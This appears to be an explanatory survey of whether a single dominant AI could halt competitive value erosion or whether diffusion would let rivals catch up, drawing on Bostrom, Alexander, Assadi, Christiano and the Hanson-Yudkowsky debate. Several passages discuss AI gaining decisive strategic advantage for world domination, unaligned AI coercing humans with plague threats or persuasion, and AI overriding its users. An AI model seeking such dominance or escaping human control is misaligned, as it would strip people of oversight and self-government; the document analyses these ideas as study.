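# Would a single dominant AI end competitive selection, or would its advantage spread to rivals?

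## The question and its terms

For about two decades, writers on artificial intelligence and the long-term future have argued over what unchecked competition would do to the things people care about. Some expect competition among firms, states and eventually machines to gradually remove whatever humans value but competitors can do without, such as leisure, art or perhaps conscious experience. They think only a power with no rivals could stop this, and many of them have in mind a single AI system far ahead of all the rest. Sceptics doubt that anyone could stay that far ahead, because rivals buy, copy or steal what makes a leader strong. As long as rivals can do this, nobody can end the competition.

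The case for a single dominant AI as the remedy needs three claims, which people often run together:

1. The erosion claim: competition, left alone, gradually removes valued things that bring no competitive advantage.
2. The lead claim: one AI system can gain a decisive lead over every rival and keep it.
3. The halting claim: a system with such a lead would in fact stop the process.

It is quite possible to accept one of these and reject the others. Somebody who believes the erosion claim but thinks that technology always spreads has a problem with no cure. Somebody who believes the lead claim but doubts the erosion claim will see a dominant AI as a danger with little to set against it. And an AI with no rivals might care nothing for human values, or might find its own copies competing with one another. Needing all three is demanding. A reader who gave each claim a 70% chance, and treated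 them as independent, would give the whole package about 34%. (The claims are probably not independent, and the 70% is only for illustration.)

### Competitive selection

Competitive selection is the process by which variants that gain resources or copies faster come to make up more of a population, whether or not anyone wants this. It requires that members of the population differ (variation), that they pass their differences on to offspring, copies or imitators (inheritance), and that the differences affect how many successors each member leaves or how many resources it gathers (differing success). These conditions can be met without genes. Software can be copied exactly, firms imitate each other's methods, and states borrow each other's weapons and tax systems. Selection stops if any one condition is missing, because identical members leave nothing to select among, an advantage that is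 not passed on cannot accumulate, and a difference that does not affect success does not help any variant spread.

Small advantages go a long way. Take a population of software agents in which 99% are of an ordinary type and 1% are a variant that copies itself 5% faster, so that for every 100 copies the ordinary agents leave per round, the same number of variants leaves 105. The ratio of variants to ordinary agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each round. After *n* rounds it is 1.05ⁿ/99. The variants reach half the population when 1.05ⁿ = 99, which gives

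*n* = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 rounds.

Nobody chose this outcome, and no agent needs to have noticed it. The change is small for a long time, and after 47 rounds the variants are still only about 9% of the population. Once they make up half the population, they take another 94 rounds to reach 99%. If the whole population is growing, the ordinary agents may even increase in number throughout and still end up as a tiny share of it.

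In the example, the size of a variant's advantage affects how long it takes to spread more than its initial rarity does. A variant that starts as one in a million needs about 283 rounds to reach half, only three times as long as the original variant. With an advantage of 1% instead of 5%, the original variant needs about 462 rounds. The total time also depends on the length of a round. Ninety-four human generations take well over two thousand years, whereas software that copies itself daily would get through ninety-four rounds in about three months.

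Selection can occur without value erosion, which is the gradual loss, through competition, of things people value that bring no competitive advantage. The variant's extra 5% might come from cheating customers, or it might come from being more honest and so attracting more of them. The arithmetic therefore doesn't show that anything of value disappears. The erosion claim also needs the premise that sooner or later the winning margin comes from giving up something worth keeping, and that premise is much harder to establish than the arithmetic.

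### One power or many

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. He borrowed the term from set theory, where it means a set with one member. A singleton in Bostrom's sense can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. Even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

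A singleton need not be an AI. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a moral code that enforces itself. Followers of such a code favour one another, so once there are enough of them and they can check on each other, everyone else has a selfish reason to join. A singleton also need not be uniform or intrusive. Like a liberal state, it could let its inhabitants pursue quite different goals, and it could limit its own role to guaranteeing security in the background.

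A leading AI need not become a singleton. A superintelligent machine is a singleton only if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. An AI model could beat every other on every test and still fall far short of this if the company that owns it is subject to the courts, buys its electricity from someone else and faces competition from rivals' next releases. Most talk of "winning" the AI race is about this ordinary kind of commercial lead.

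The definition also leaves open whether a singleton would be good. Bostrom describes all singletons as able to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that every party would prefer to end. Whether they use that ability, and for whom, depends on their goals. *Singleton*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum much concerned with AI risk, points out that a singleton need not support a civilisation and might destroy one on coming to power. The halting claim therefore does not follow from the definition, because it requires the dominant system to have the right aims as well as the power.

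The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar world, like the present one, with several independent powers, none able to dictate to the rest. To form a singleton by force, one party would need what Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. A party could have this advantage without forming a singleton. A government, for example, might decline to use its lead or hesitate until the lead was gone. In the 2005 note, Bostrom describes how a leader could form a singleton by using its technological superiority to stop others from catching up, above all in the technologies on which its own security depends. A singleton could also form without such a lead, through treaties or a gradual convergence of values.

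Diffusion, the spread of a technology or method from its originator to others, is an obstacle for the leader. It can happen through sale, publication, imitation, staff movement or theft. AI can also spread through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Diffusion creates difficulties for both sides of the argument. It closes leads, which counts against the lead claim. But imitation is also a form of inheritance, so where rivals copy whatever works, a practice that succeeds by sacrificing something valuable can spread through an industry even if no firm goes bankrupt.

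Diffusion can also be protective. If one state adopts a ruinous economic system, Bostrom notes, other states may overtake it, some of its people may emigrate, and science and technology from elsewhere may eventually filter in. A singleton that goes bad would have no other states to provide these remedies. The danger is lock-in, a state in which a set of values or institutions persists indefinitely because nothing can displace it. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be stable forever if surveillance and similar technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. Advocates of a singleton want that permanence because it would protect its values from competition, but it would protect a terrible regime equally well.

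Bostrom judged it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He extrapolated from the long rise from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies, but he conceded in the same note that some technologies, including cryptography, may work against this trend. His prediction also leaves open whether the singleton would be an AI.

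### Where the question came from

The question took its current form in the early 2000s. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, which had circulated in draft since 2001, argued that if evolution's default course leads to the loss of everything we value, only a singleton could change it. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI risk writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI project could quickly overtake the rest of the world or improvements would spread among many projects.

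The worry reached a much wider audience through Scott Alexander's long blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which is partly a commentary on Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". Ginsberg makes Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, into an emblem of modern civilisation. For Alexander, Moloch stands for the reason a state of affairs can persist even though everyone hates it. Usually nobody is in charge of keeping it going, and each person is responding sensibly to the incentives that everyone else's behaviour creates.

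In what Alexander calls a multipolar trap, competitors can do better at some goal by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice get ahead of those who refuse, until everyone has made it. Their relative positions are then about the same as when they began, but everyone is worse off.

In the fish-farm case, a thousand identical farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm on the lake by $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, they earn nothing. A filter that removes the waste costs $300 a month. If every farm installs one, each earns $700. If a farmer called Steve then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699 each.

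When *k* farms pollute, a polluting farm earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and a filtering farm earns 700 − *k*. Whatever the others do, a farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so he gains $299 while costing the other 999 farms $999 between them. Once more than 300 farms pollute, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they had when everybody filtered. With 400 polluting, Steve earns $600 and the farmers who kept their filters on earn $300. Steve then proposes a pact, and everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999. Because nothing enforces the pact, each signer would still gain $299 by switching off his filter, and farmers start switching off their filters again.

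The farmers in this story give in because they see a neighbour doing better. Alexander's case of rats on an island involves selection in the stricter sense. The rats live pleasantly and make art until their numbers reach what the island can feed. From then on, a sect that gives up art to spend more time finding food loses slightly fewer members in each generation, until no artists are left, without any rat having to change its mind. The difference matters for remedies because a community of fish farmers could resist temptation on principle, but rats that kept making art on principle would still die out.

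Actual life is better than this, so something must be holding the traps back, and Alexander names four restraints. The first is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it eat without much struggle until their numbers catch up with the supply, and Alexander thinks the modern world is in a similar interval. The second is physical limits. A slave-owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, and a sect that wants as many children as possible is still limited by the nine months each pregnancy takes. The third, which the essay calls utility maximisation, is that many competitions are won by pleasing people. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia must satisfy its customers and attract workers, however ruthless its owner. The fourth is coordination, meaning agreements and some way of enforcing them. Governments are the obvious example, but guilds and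 schoolchildren who shun a cheat also coordinate.

Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves in moments, so births would no longer be limited and the growing population would soon use up the surplus. A plantation that picks its coffee with robots doesn't need to attract workers, and people without wages can't buy the coffee. Even now the link between profit and human wishes is weak, because a plantation can outcompete its rivals by using a pesticide that raises yields but sickens customers, if they never find out. The fourth, coordination, depends on institutions full of people competing for office, money and status. An absolute monarch would in principle be free of all such competition, but Alexander concedes that everyone would then depend on the whims of one person, who could be someone like Stalin.

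As a remedy, the essay proposes building something better than a monarch. "Only another god can kill Moloch," Alexander writes, by which he means a superintelligence that shares human values and, with no rival to fear, tends the world like a gardener. This is the most vivid form of the three-part claim, but nearly all of the essay's examples support the erosion claim. Alexander relies on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the idea that such a machine is within reach.

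Critics have also disputed the erosion claim. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on another blog, objects that the essay seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that lowering selfishness from 100% to 95% would change the outcome. In the fish-farm example, whether this is right seems to depend on what the 5% means. A farmer who valued a neighbour's dollar at five cents of his own would weigh a gain of $299 against a harm of about $50, and would still switch off the filter. He would leave it on only if he valued that dollar at about thirty cents or more. But if 5% of the farmers, fifty people, were willing to inspect filters and penalise cheats at their own expense, the pact might well hold.

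In Overcoming Bias' *Earth*, Hanson objects that Alexander has no empirical or theoretical proof that competition will force our descendants to give up everything they value. That seems right. A list of traps shows that the mechanism exists, but not how far it runs before one of the restraints stops it. Hanson also points out that cooperation and competition are usually nested. Employees cooperate within a firm, the firm competes in a market, and the market operates under a state that competes with other states. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about the outermost layer.

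## The argument that only a single power could stop selection

Bostrom wrote *The Future of Human Evolution* against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep producing good things because it has already produced brains, language and science. He objects that some of that progress may have been luck, which is hard to notice afterwards. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, every observer would still live on one of the exceptions and look back on a long run of success. He adds that a trend can hold for billions of years and then turn bad, and most of the paper is about how this might happen.

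Bostrom sees no strong reason to think that the bad course is the default, or that it isn't. His case for a singleton therefore depends on a condition, that the bad course is the default, which is easy to overlook. If readers overlook it, the paper seems to establish the erosion claim, which Bostrom didn't set out to do.

### Two futures without value

Both of Bostrom's scenarios involve uploading, a hypothetical technique for scanning a brain in enough detail to run the mind as software. In the first, the mindless outsourcers, uploads copy themselves freely and compete for work. Engineers learn to split minds into modules and to connect modules from different minds. An upload can then buy arithmetic from a specialist instead of doing it itself, and the same goes for language and eventually for decisions about its own life. More efficient uploads gradually displace those that insist on doing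 everything themselves. The result could be an enormous and technically brilliant economy in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom objects to this outcome because nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth, not because machines would have replaced biological humans.

The scenario depends on an engineering guess. Perhaps the most efficient unit is a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind, because a mathematics module works well only with a language module made to fit it, in which case something like human minds would survive. Bostrom replies that human minds evolved under the limits of neurons, which nobody can copy at will or link to other brains at high speed, so the best design without those limits could be very different. His reply gives a reason to doubt that human-like minds would survive, but it doesn't show that they wouldn't.

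In the second scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers remain conscious but spend their lives on repetitive labour that improves some measure of output in the eighth decimal place. They no longer have humour, love, games, art or friendship. Humans enjoy these things because doing so helped their ancestors to reproduce, and nothing guarantees that it will continue to help.

### Why present comforts are weak evidence

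Bostrom argues that the leisure and art people enjoy today don't show that competition is harmless, because humans live in an evolutionary disequilibrium, where their inherited desires no longer match what would maximise their number of descendants. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and few men do. If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, evolution would probably produce people with a direct desire for offspring or a strong dislike of birth control. Culture could spread such attitudes sooner. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control, whose women had nine children on average.

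Slow reproduction has also helped. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Humans take about fifteen years to mature, whereas an upload's copy is an adult from the start. A thousand uploads that doubled their number every week would outnumber the present human population within six months, and no welfare programme could guarantee them all an income for long. Settling space would not solve the problem, because even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light in all directions would increase its resources only as a power of time, while an unchecked population grows exponentially.

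A sceptic could object that people also danced and joked in the Stone Age, when they were presumably closer to equilibrium, so perhaps these habits help people compete. Biologists explain some of them as signals that are hard to fake. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is fit enough to carry it, and wit may similarly show that a person has a capable brain. Bostrom doubts that this would protect such habits in future. Much display is meant to attract mates, and uploads would not reproduce sexually. Lenders already trust bank statements more than Rolex watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most showing off pointless. Some signals are also pure waste, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth.

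### Why a local power cannot solve it

Bostrom uses "eudaemonic" for agents that keep their consciousness and their interest in worthwhile activities. They could lose to competitors by running out of resources and dying out, or by becoming a shrinking share of the population with a shrinking share of the wealth, even if their numbers don't fall. Bostrom counts the second outcome as a disaster too, since the rest of the universe's resources would go to agents whose lives have no value.

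Bostrom considers two remedies. The first is to stop harmful variants from arising. Error-correcting codes could make software copying almost perfect, so random mutation is not much of a problem. But agents also change when they learn, upgrade themselves or exchange modules, and nobody can predict every result. Preventing all such changes might require a completely static society, which he thinks would be undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure for an advantage, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

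The other remedy is to change the fitness function, which determines how many successors an agent has in a given environment, based on its traits. Laws and taxes already do this. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, which would cost less than a ban because outsourcing would continue where it was most useful. The government would not need to suppress every other kind of agent. If robots without feelings owned property and did useful work, eudaemonic agents could end up with more resources, even if their share of the total fell.

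Markets alone might not ensure that eudaemonic agents survive, even if everyone wanted them to. More productive agents might steal from them or lobby for favourable laws. Eudaemonic agents might also lose their values over time, or have offspring who did not share them. And the survival of worthwhile life in the distant future is a public good, so each person has a reason to leave others to provide it.

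So far the argument supports having a government, which most countries already have. The case for a singleton rests on competition between governments. In an invented example, two powers begin with equal wealth. One puts everything into growth and grows by 3% a year, while the other taxes its most productive members to support art and leisure and grows by 2%. After a century the second power owns about 27% of their combined wealth, and after five centuries less than 1%, although by then it is some 20,000 times as rich as when it started. Selection now acts on powers instead of individuals. A power that foresaw this might cut its support for the arts long before it was in any danger. A singleton has no rival to outgrow it, so it can be inefficient without losing its position.

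The growth example also shows where the argument is weakest. The gentler power is rich and, if nobody can conquer it, secure. Bostrom thinks it questionable whether eudaemonic agents could hold off more efficient rivals indefinitely, but he doesn't prove that they couldn't. He describes how some might survive a general war. If advanced agents could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, rival coalitions would bargain for members, and eudaemonic agents who joined the winning side on good terms would be safe from then on. He regards this as a wasteful, risky and indirect route to a singleton, since the winning alliance would itself be one.

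### Assadi's three ways out

A more recent paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, considers a wider range of things that could stop competition. It defines an evolutionary future as one in which rivalry has pushed the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen," whether that future is good or bad. Competition that somebody set up for a purpose, like a regulated market, doesn't make a future evolutionary, and neither does a compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied. The definition depends on what people would have chosen beforehand. Assadi explains in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, that the agents who end up living in any future will probably find it reasonable, because agents who like their circumstances tend to function better in them.

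Assadi's historical case is the rise of farming. Farming yields more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people and usually won when they fought hunter-gatherers over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, until nearly everyone was a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in the history of the human race, but Assadi argues that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it.

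This is better evidence than a thought experiment. It shows competition spreading a way of life across most of the world even though it harmed people's health, both by displacing people and by making them imitate their neighbours. Still, Assadi presents it only as a plausible reading of the genetic and archaeological record, and foragers left no record of what they would have preferred.

Modern societies do many things that seem to put them at a competitive disadvantage. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which are generally more dangerous. Two features of the present might explain why competition hasn't eliminated such practices. Incomes are far above subsistence, a condition that Hanson calls the "dreamtime" and expects to end. Technology also changes so fast that the best institutions for one set of machines are out of date before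 they have spread everywhere. If technology eventually stopped improving, the best institutions would have time to spread.

Three conditions could each prevent an evolutionary future, though none of them is certain to:

- **World government.** A government with a monopoly on force everywhere could ban practices that pay but that nobody wants. It could arise by consent or by conquest, and it would also have to last. One that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have governed for only a small part of the time that life on Earth has left.
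- **Strong multilateral coordination.** Independent powers could agree on rules and enforce them among themselves.
- **Strong defensive advantage.** If nobody could successfully attack anyone else, each power could ignore what its competitors were doing.

Assadi takes an example of coordination without a ruler from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot along every day. Anyone who cheated would be in somebody else's spot, and that person had reason to complain, so the fishers could police the system themselves. Countries have also coordinated without a ruler, on a larger scale, to restrict chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

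States find this harder when their survival is at stake. Drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, Assadi names two obstacles that would remain even if every leader were rational. States have private information about their own strength, which they often can't reveal without weakening themselves. They also can't guarantee that they will keep to an agreement later. Suppose both sides agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed territory accordingly. The stronger side can then use its 60% of the territory to demand more. Better lie detection, money held in escrow or machines built jointly to enforce a treaty might help, but technology can also help cheats. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write software that would check whether objects presented for dismantling were real nuclear warheads, but with a hidden flaw that let fakes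 pass. The winning program looked sound but accepted objects containing very little fissile material.

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to coordinate far better than people do, because they could show each other their code and modify themselves to keep promises. Assadi is not convinced, because if such systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own workings about as poorly as humans understand their brains.

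The defensive condition is the least familiar. Distance can protect a group as well as an army could. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life for millennia after farming had spread over the continents, because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will also carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them.

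Coordination or defence could stop selection without a single winner. The disagreement with Bostrom is partly about definitions, since his singletons include stable alliances and self-enforcing moral codes, and a sufficiently firm treaty system would qualify. Defence is a real exception, because it would leave many independent powers with no common authority over them. None of the three conditions requires a single dominant AI, so anyone who proposes one as the way to end competitive selection has to explain why it is a likelier or safer means than a treaty or strong defences.

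### A lower bound, with invented numbers

Assadi turns the three conditions into a calculation. If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all three are missing, its probability must be at least the probability that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

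Assadi gives no estimates. Purely for illustration, take 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21.

A person with these beliefs should give an evolutionary future at least a 21% chance, assuming humanity neither goes extinct nor loses control to AI first. If there is a 10% chance of one of those disasters, the bound falls to 0.21 × 0.9, or about 19%. These are lower bounds because a world government might exist and do nothing about competition.

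On the same numbers, more of the probability of escaping selection comes from a world with several powers (0.49) than from a world government (0.30). The 0.49 is the sum of coordination without a world government (0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28) and defence without either (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21). Other inputs would change this result. To push the lower bound below 1%, someone would have to be about 80% confident in each condition at its stage of the calculation, since 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Assadi concludes only that it would be a serious mistake to rule out an evolutionary future.

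The argument's weak point is the premise that an evolutionary future is unavoidable without these conditions. A group of writers who are otherwise quite worried about AI think values could survive open competition.

### Compete first, spend later

Assadi credits Carl Shulman, who works on the long-term future, with the first argument of this kind, in 2012. In it, two civilisations begin to settle an empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill it with happy people and the other wants only to expand. The first can expand as fast as its rival if it waits until there is nothing left to claim before making people happy, so its goal doesn't have to put it at a disadvantage.

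Its only handicap as it spreads is that its probes must carry an instruction about what to do at the end. A self-copying probe already needs a great deal of data, engines and manufacturing equipment, so the extra instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, far less than the random variation in the distances between stars. In an infinite universe even this handicap would eventually be fatal, but in ours distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach them, so the race ends before the handicap matters.

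Paul Christiano (2013) argues more generally, in *Why might the future be good?*, that an agent that cares about the future has a reason to survive, gather resources and defend itself, whatever its final goals. Selection should therefore favour patience over selfishness. For example, investors who are willing to wait earn higher returns and eventually own most of the wealth. Christiano argues that the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then.

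History doesn't look like this, and Christiano offers two reasons. Animals rarely plan far ahead, so evolution had to give them immediate appetites for food and offspring. And until now nobody has been able to copy their own values faithfully. Children differ from their parents, and a charitable foundation can only grow by hiring staff, who gradually pull its values back towards those of the people available for hire. If machines could plan properly and pass on their goals intact, neither problem would remain.

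The argument works because it replaces a disadvantage in every round of competition with a single long delay. The software variant that copied itself 5% faster took over its population because its advantage applied in every round. A civilisation that matches its rivals step for step and postpones its music and friendships gives them no such advantage. But it must wait a very long time, and the strategy works only if it eventually becomes safe to stop competing. If rivals can attack at any point, whoever stops first loses everything. Assadi therefore discusses the idea under defensive advantage, and doubts that people would give up so much for benefits so far away.

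Christiano later examined how far competitors can copy one another. His essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) supposes that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that the humans could divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI and following the same strategy. By symmetry, every group should end up with as much influence as the AI, which leaves humans with 99%. This argument requires that whenever the AI can use a strategy to gain long-run influence, a similar-sized group of humans can use a corresponding strategy to gain a similar amount. The humans must also be able to decide later what to do with their influence, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

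Christiano lists eleven ways this could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to build capable AI systems that pursue human goals, in which case they cannot copy a strategy of building one. Several others arise because humans are fragile. An AI that doesn't need a living biosphere can threaten to release a plague, and it can try to talk people out of their values. A reckless 1% could also threaten to destroy the world unless it received half, a threat the other 99% could not usefully make.

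One way the assumption fails is that humans want things now as well as later. If the AI devotes all of its 1% to gaining future influence and humans devote only a tenth of their 99%, the AI ends up with 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9% of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss that doesn't change the general picture, and he adds that a majority could recover some of it by taxing savers. He concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on. A majority can also stop a dangerous minority, which is better than imitating it.

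Wei Dai, who often writes on these questions, disputes the optimism in the comments on the essay. One mistake people make is failing to understand a subtle strategy, which they then can't copy. An AI that deferred to its users' mistakes would compete badly against one that deferred to nobody, but an AI that overrode those mistakes would be harder to control.

Another objection is that patient people may have bad values. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of Christiano published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that religious and political fanatics may care about the distant future as much as anyone. In its model, patient people with values Christiano would accept begin as 1% of the population and fanatics as 0.2%. The first group has a growth rate of 1.5, the fanatics 1.8 and everyone else 1. The first group rises to just over 20% of the population, then declines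 as the fanatics take over. The rates are arbitrary, and it seems implausible that any sect could sustain the fanatics' rate indefinitely. But the objection does limit what the patience argument can show, because if selection favors neither good nor bad long-term values, the outcome depends on how much each group starts with and how well it recruits.

### The cost of keeping one's successors loyal

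The patience argument also assumes that agents can keep their values intact throughout the competition. A commenter on Christiano's 2013 post asked why such agents would be able to survive against rivals that plan badly and whose values drift. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it first won some irreversible victory. The commenter then clarified that the stable-valued agents humans can build in time might be too inefficient to survive against other designs, even if they could survive as a singleton.

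The doubt becomes more serious when agents must keep redesigning themselves. An exact copy of an agent is easy to make but no smarter than the original, and a rival may be building something better. Each new agent might have slightly different goals from its maker. An agent with particular values therefore has to test every successor before handing over power, while one that is content for almost any descendant to flourish can skip most of the tests. This puts the first agent at a disadvantage in every generation, and the disadvantage compounds.

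Suppose, again using an invented figure, that testing leaves a careful lineage with 1% fewer resources than a careless one at each redesign. After 100 redesigns it has about 37% of what its rival has, and after 500 it has less than 1%. It could avoid this loss by testing less, but if each redesign then preserved only 99% of what the lineage cared about, its original values would fade at the same rate. Competition would tend to favour some intermediate degree of loyalty to those values, and values would keep drifting and being selected. Countries faced a similar choice about whether to found distant colonies. Those that did often lost control of them, but some of the colonies became extremely influential, and more cautious countries left no such descendants.

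A careful lineage could use the safety pacts Bostrom suggests, in which an agent authorises a trusted party, perhaps an earlier copy of itself, to undo any change that the agent would have rejected in advance. Testing may also come to take few resources, and the need for redesign may eventually end. In an interview with Hear This Idea, Assadi says that fixed laws of nature probably imply a best way of doing most things, so progress must eventually slow down. After that, exact copying would be enough. The worrying period comes before then, when designs change fast and nobody can yet check them reliably. Little selection will have taken place if capable systems learn to make binding agreements early in this period. If they learn late, the values that survive could be those that helped early systems grab resources, and researchers have argued that selfish AI systems would do well in such conditions.

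The erosion claim is neither established nor refuted. It is strongest where keeping a value puts a competitor at a disadvantage in every round and there is no foreseeable point at which it could safely stop competing. The claim is much weaker if the disadvantage occurs only once, or if competitors can eventually stop competing and rely on good defences. The conclusion depends heavily on the size of the recurring disadvantage, and none of these arguments includes a measurement of it.

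### Hanson's acceptance of evolved values

In *Evolved Preferences*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (1997) wondered whether evolutionary pressure would change what our descendants want, or whether people like us might go on to dominate a rich and powerful civilisation. His blog post *On Evolved Values* (2021) argues that selection will change what they want. Evolution has left humans with a muddle of habits and desires that happened to produce descendants in past environments. With enough further selection, he expects both biological and artificial minds to know explicitly that they want more descendants, because a simple, abstract goal works better across many different environments.

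Hanson and Christiano both expect the winners to gather resources with the distant future in mind, but they differ over whether the winners will value anything else. In Christiano's account, an agent can expand for the sake of happiness. In Hanson's, agents that devote any resources to happiness become a shrinking share of the population. Christiano's agent can safely use its resources for happiness only if competition eventually stops. Otherwise, an observer could hardly tell it apart from an agent that values only expansion.

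Hanson calls his prediction one of the most disturbing he knows, but he has grown used to the idea that distant descendants will be strange. The only escape he sees is for a strong government of the whole civilisation to stop evolution or slow it greatly. Even that would work only until the civilisation met aliens who had kept evolving, and he fears that in the meantime it would slowly rot while clinging to its old values. He doesn't think the escape would be worth it. In a later addition to the post, he allows that there may be many stable outcomes, including some in which maximising the number of descendants also serves other values, although it might be hard to stay in one of them.

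Whether his equanimity is justified depends on whose standards count. By the foragers' standards, the spread of farming was probably a loss, and it remained one for most farmers for a very long time. After some ten thousand years, it also led to people who are richer, healthier and more literate than nearly anyone before them, and few of them would go back. Assadi draws no general comfort from this, because what spreads and what is good overlap only in part. Assadi also does not recommend a world government as the cure, because it would raise the risk of lasting global tyranny.

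## Growth models of when a lead widens and when it closes

A single AI could end competition only if no rival caught up with it first. In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machines able to help design their successors would change the world enormously. They disagreed about whether the improvements would stay inside one system or come mostly from a shared pool of knowledge, as improvements in firms and nations do. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and a transcript of a second debate in 2011. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-built AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

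### The dispute over locality

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools for improving tools. It sells almost nothing and keeps its improvements to itself until it is productive enough to enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had lost most of its funding by the early 1970s and soon dispersed. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have saved it, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

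Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because a computer mouse does not make its inventor's brain better at inventing. He expected an AI's improvements to stay local because different AIs would represent what they learn differently. Two programs that see an apple for the first time each form their own concept of it, so their thoughts are in effect written in different languages. AI projects at the time shared raw data but hardly ever shared what their programs had learned. An AI would therefore find it much easier to rewrite its own code than to sell the rewrite to an AI built differently, and the compounding gains from each improvement would go to the AI that made it.

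Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many styles and then converge on common standards, and that loners who keep to odd standards tend to lose. He seems to have been right about this. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on foom*, a later LessWrong review of the debate, notes that engineers now routinely reuse in one neural network what another has learned. They can even merge two versions of the same image generator by averaging their parameters. This compatibility removes one barrier to sharing, but a company can still prevent sharing by keeping its parameters and methods secret.

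In 2011, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether organisations can keep their insights secret from rivals. Yudkowsky said that an organisation willing to spend a bit more money can, and gave America's National Security Agency as an example. Hanson said that firms in every industry try and fail. He added that a team with thirty insights its rivals lack will usually face rivals with thirty insights of their own, so its net advantage is small unless one insight matters more than all the others. They agreed that the faster an AI passes from below human ability to above it, with every other speed held constant, the more likely a local outcome becomes. But Hanson said that the other speeds might not stay constant, and that a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month.

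In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky addresses a problem for his own view. If knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, the leading nation should pull ever further ahead of the second, but this doesn't happen. He answers that knowledge spreads between nations. China's economy was then growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. By contrast, early humans kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because the genes for better brains could not pass from one species to the other.

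Hanson had explained the chimpanzees in the same way in 2008, so the two agree about both cases and differ over which one AI will resemble. According to Hanson, the first form of life left no trace of any competitor, but the gains from farming and industry spread much more evenly, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. He asked why an AI's discoveries would not soon reach other AIs, and why their owner would not prefer to trade.

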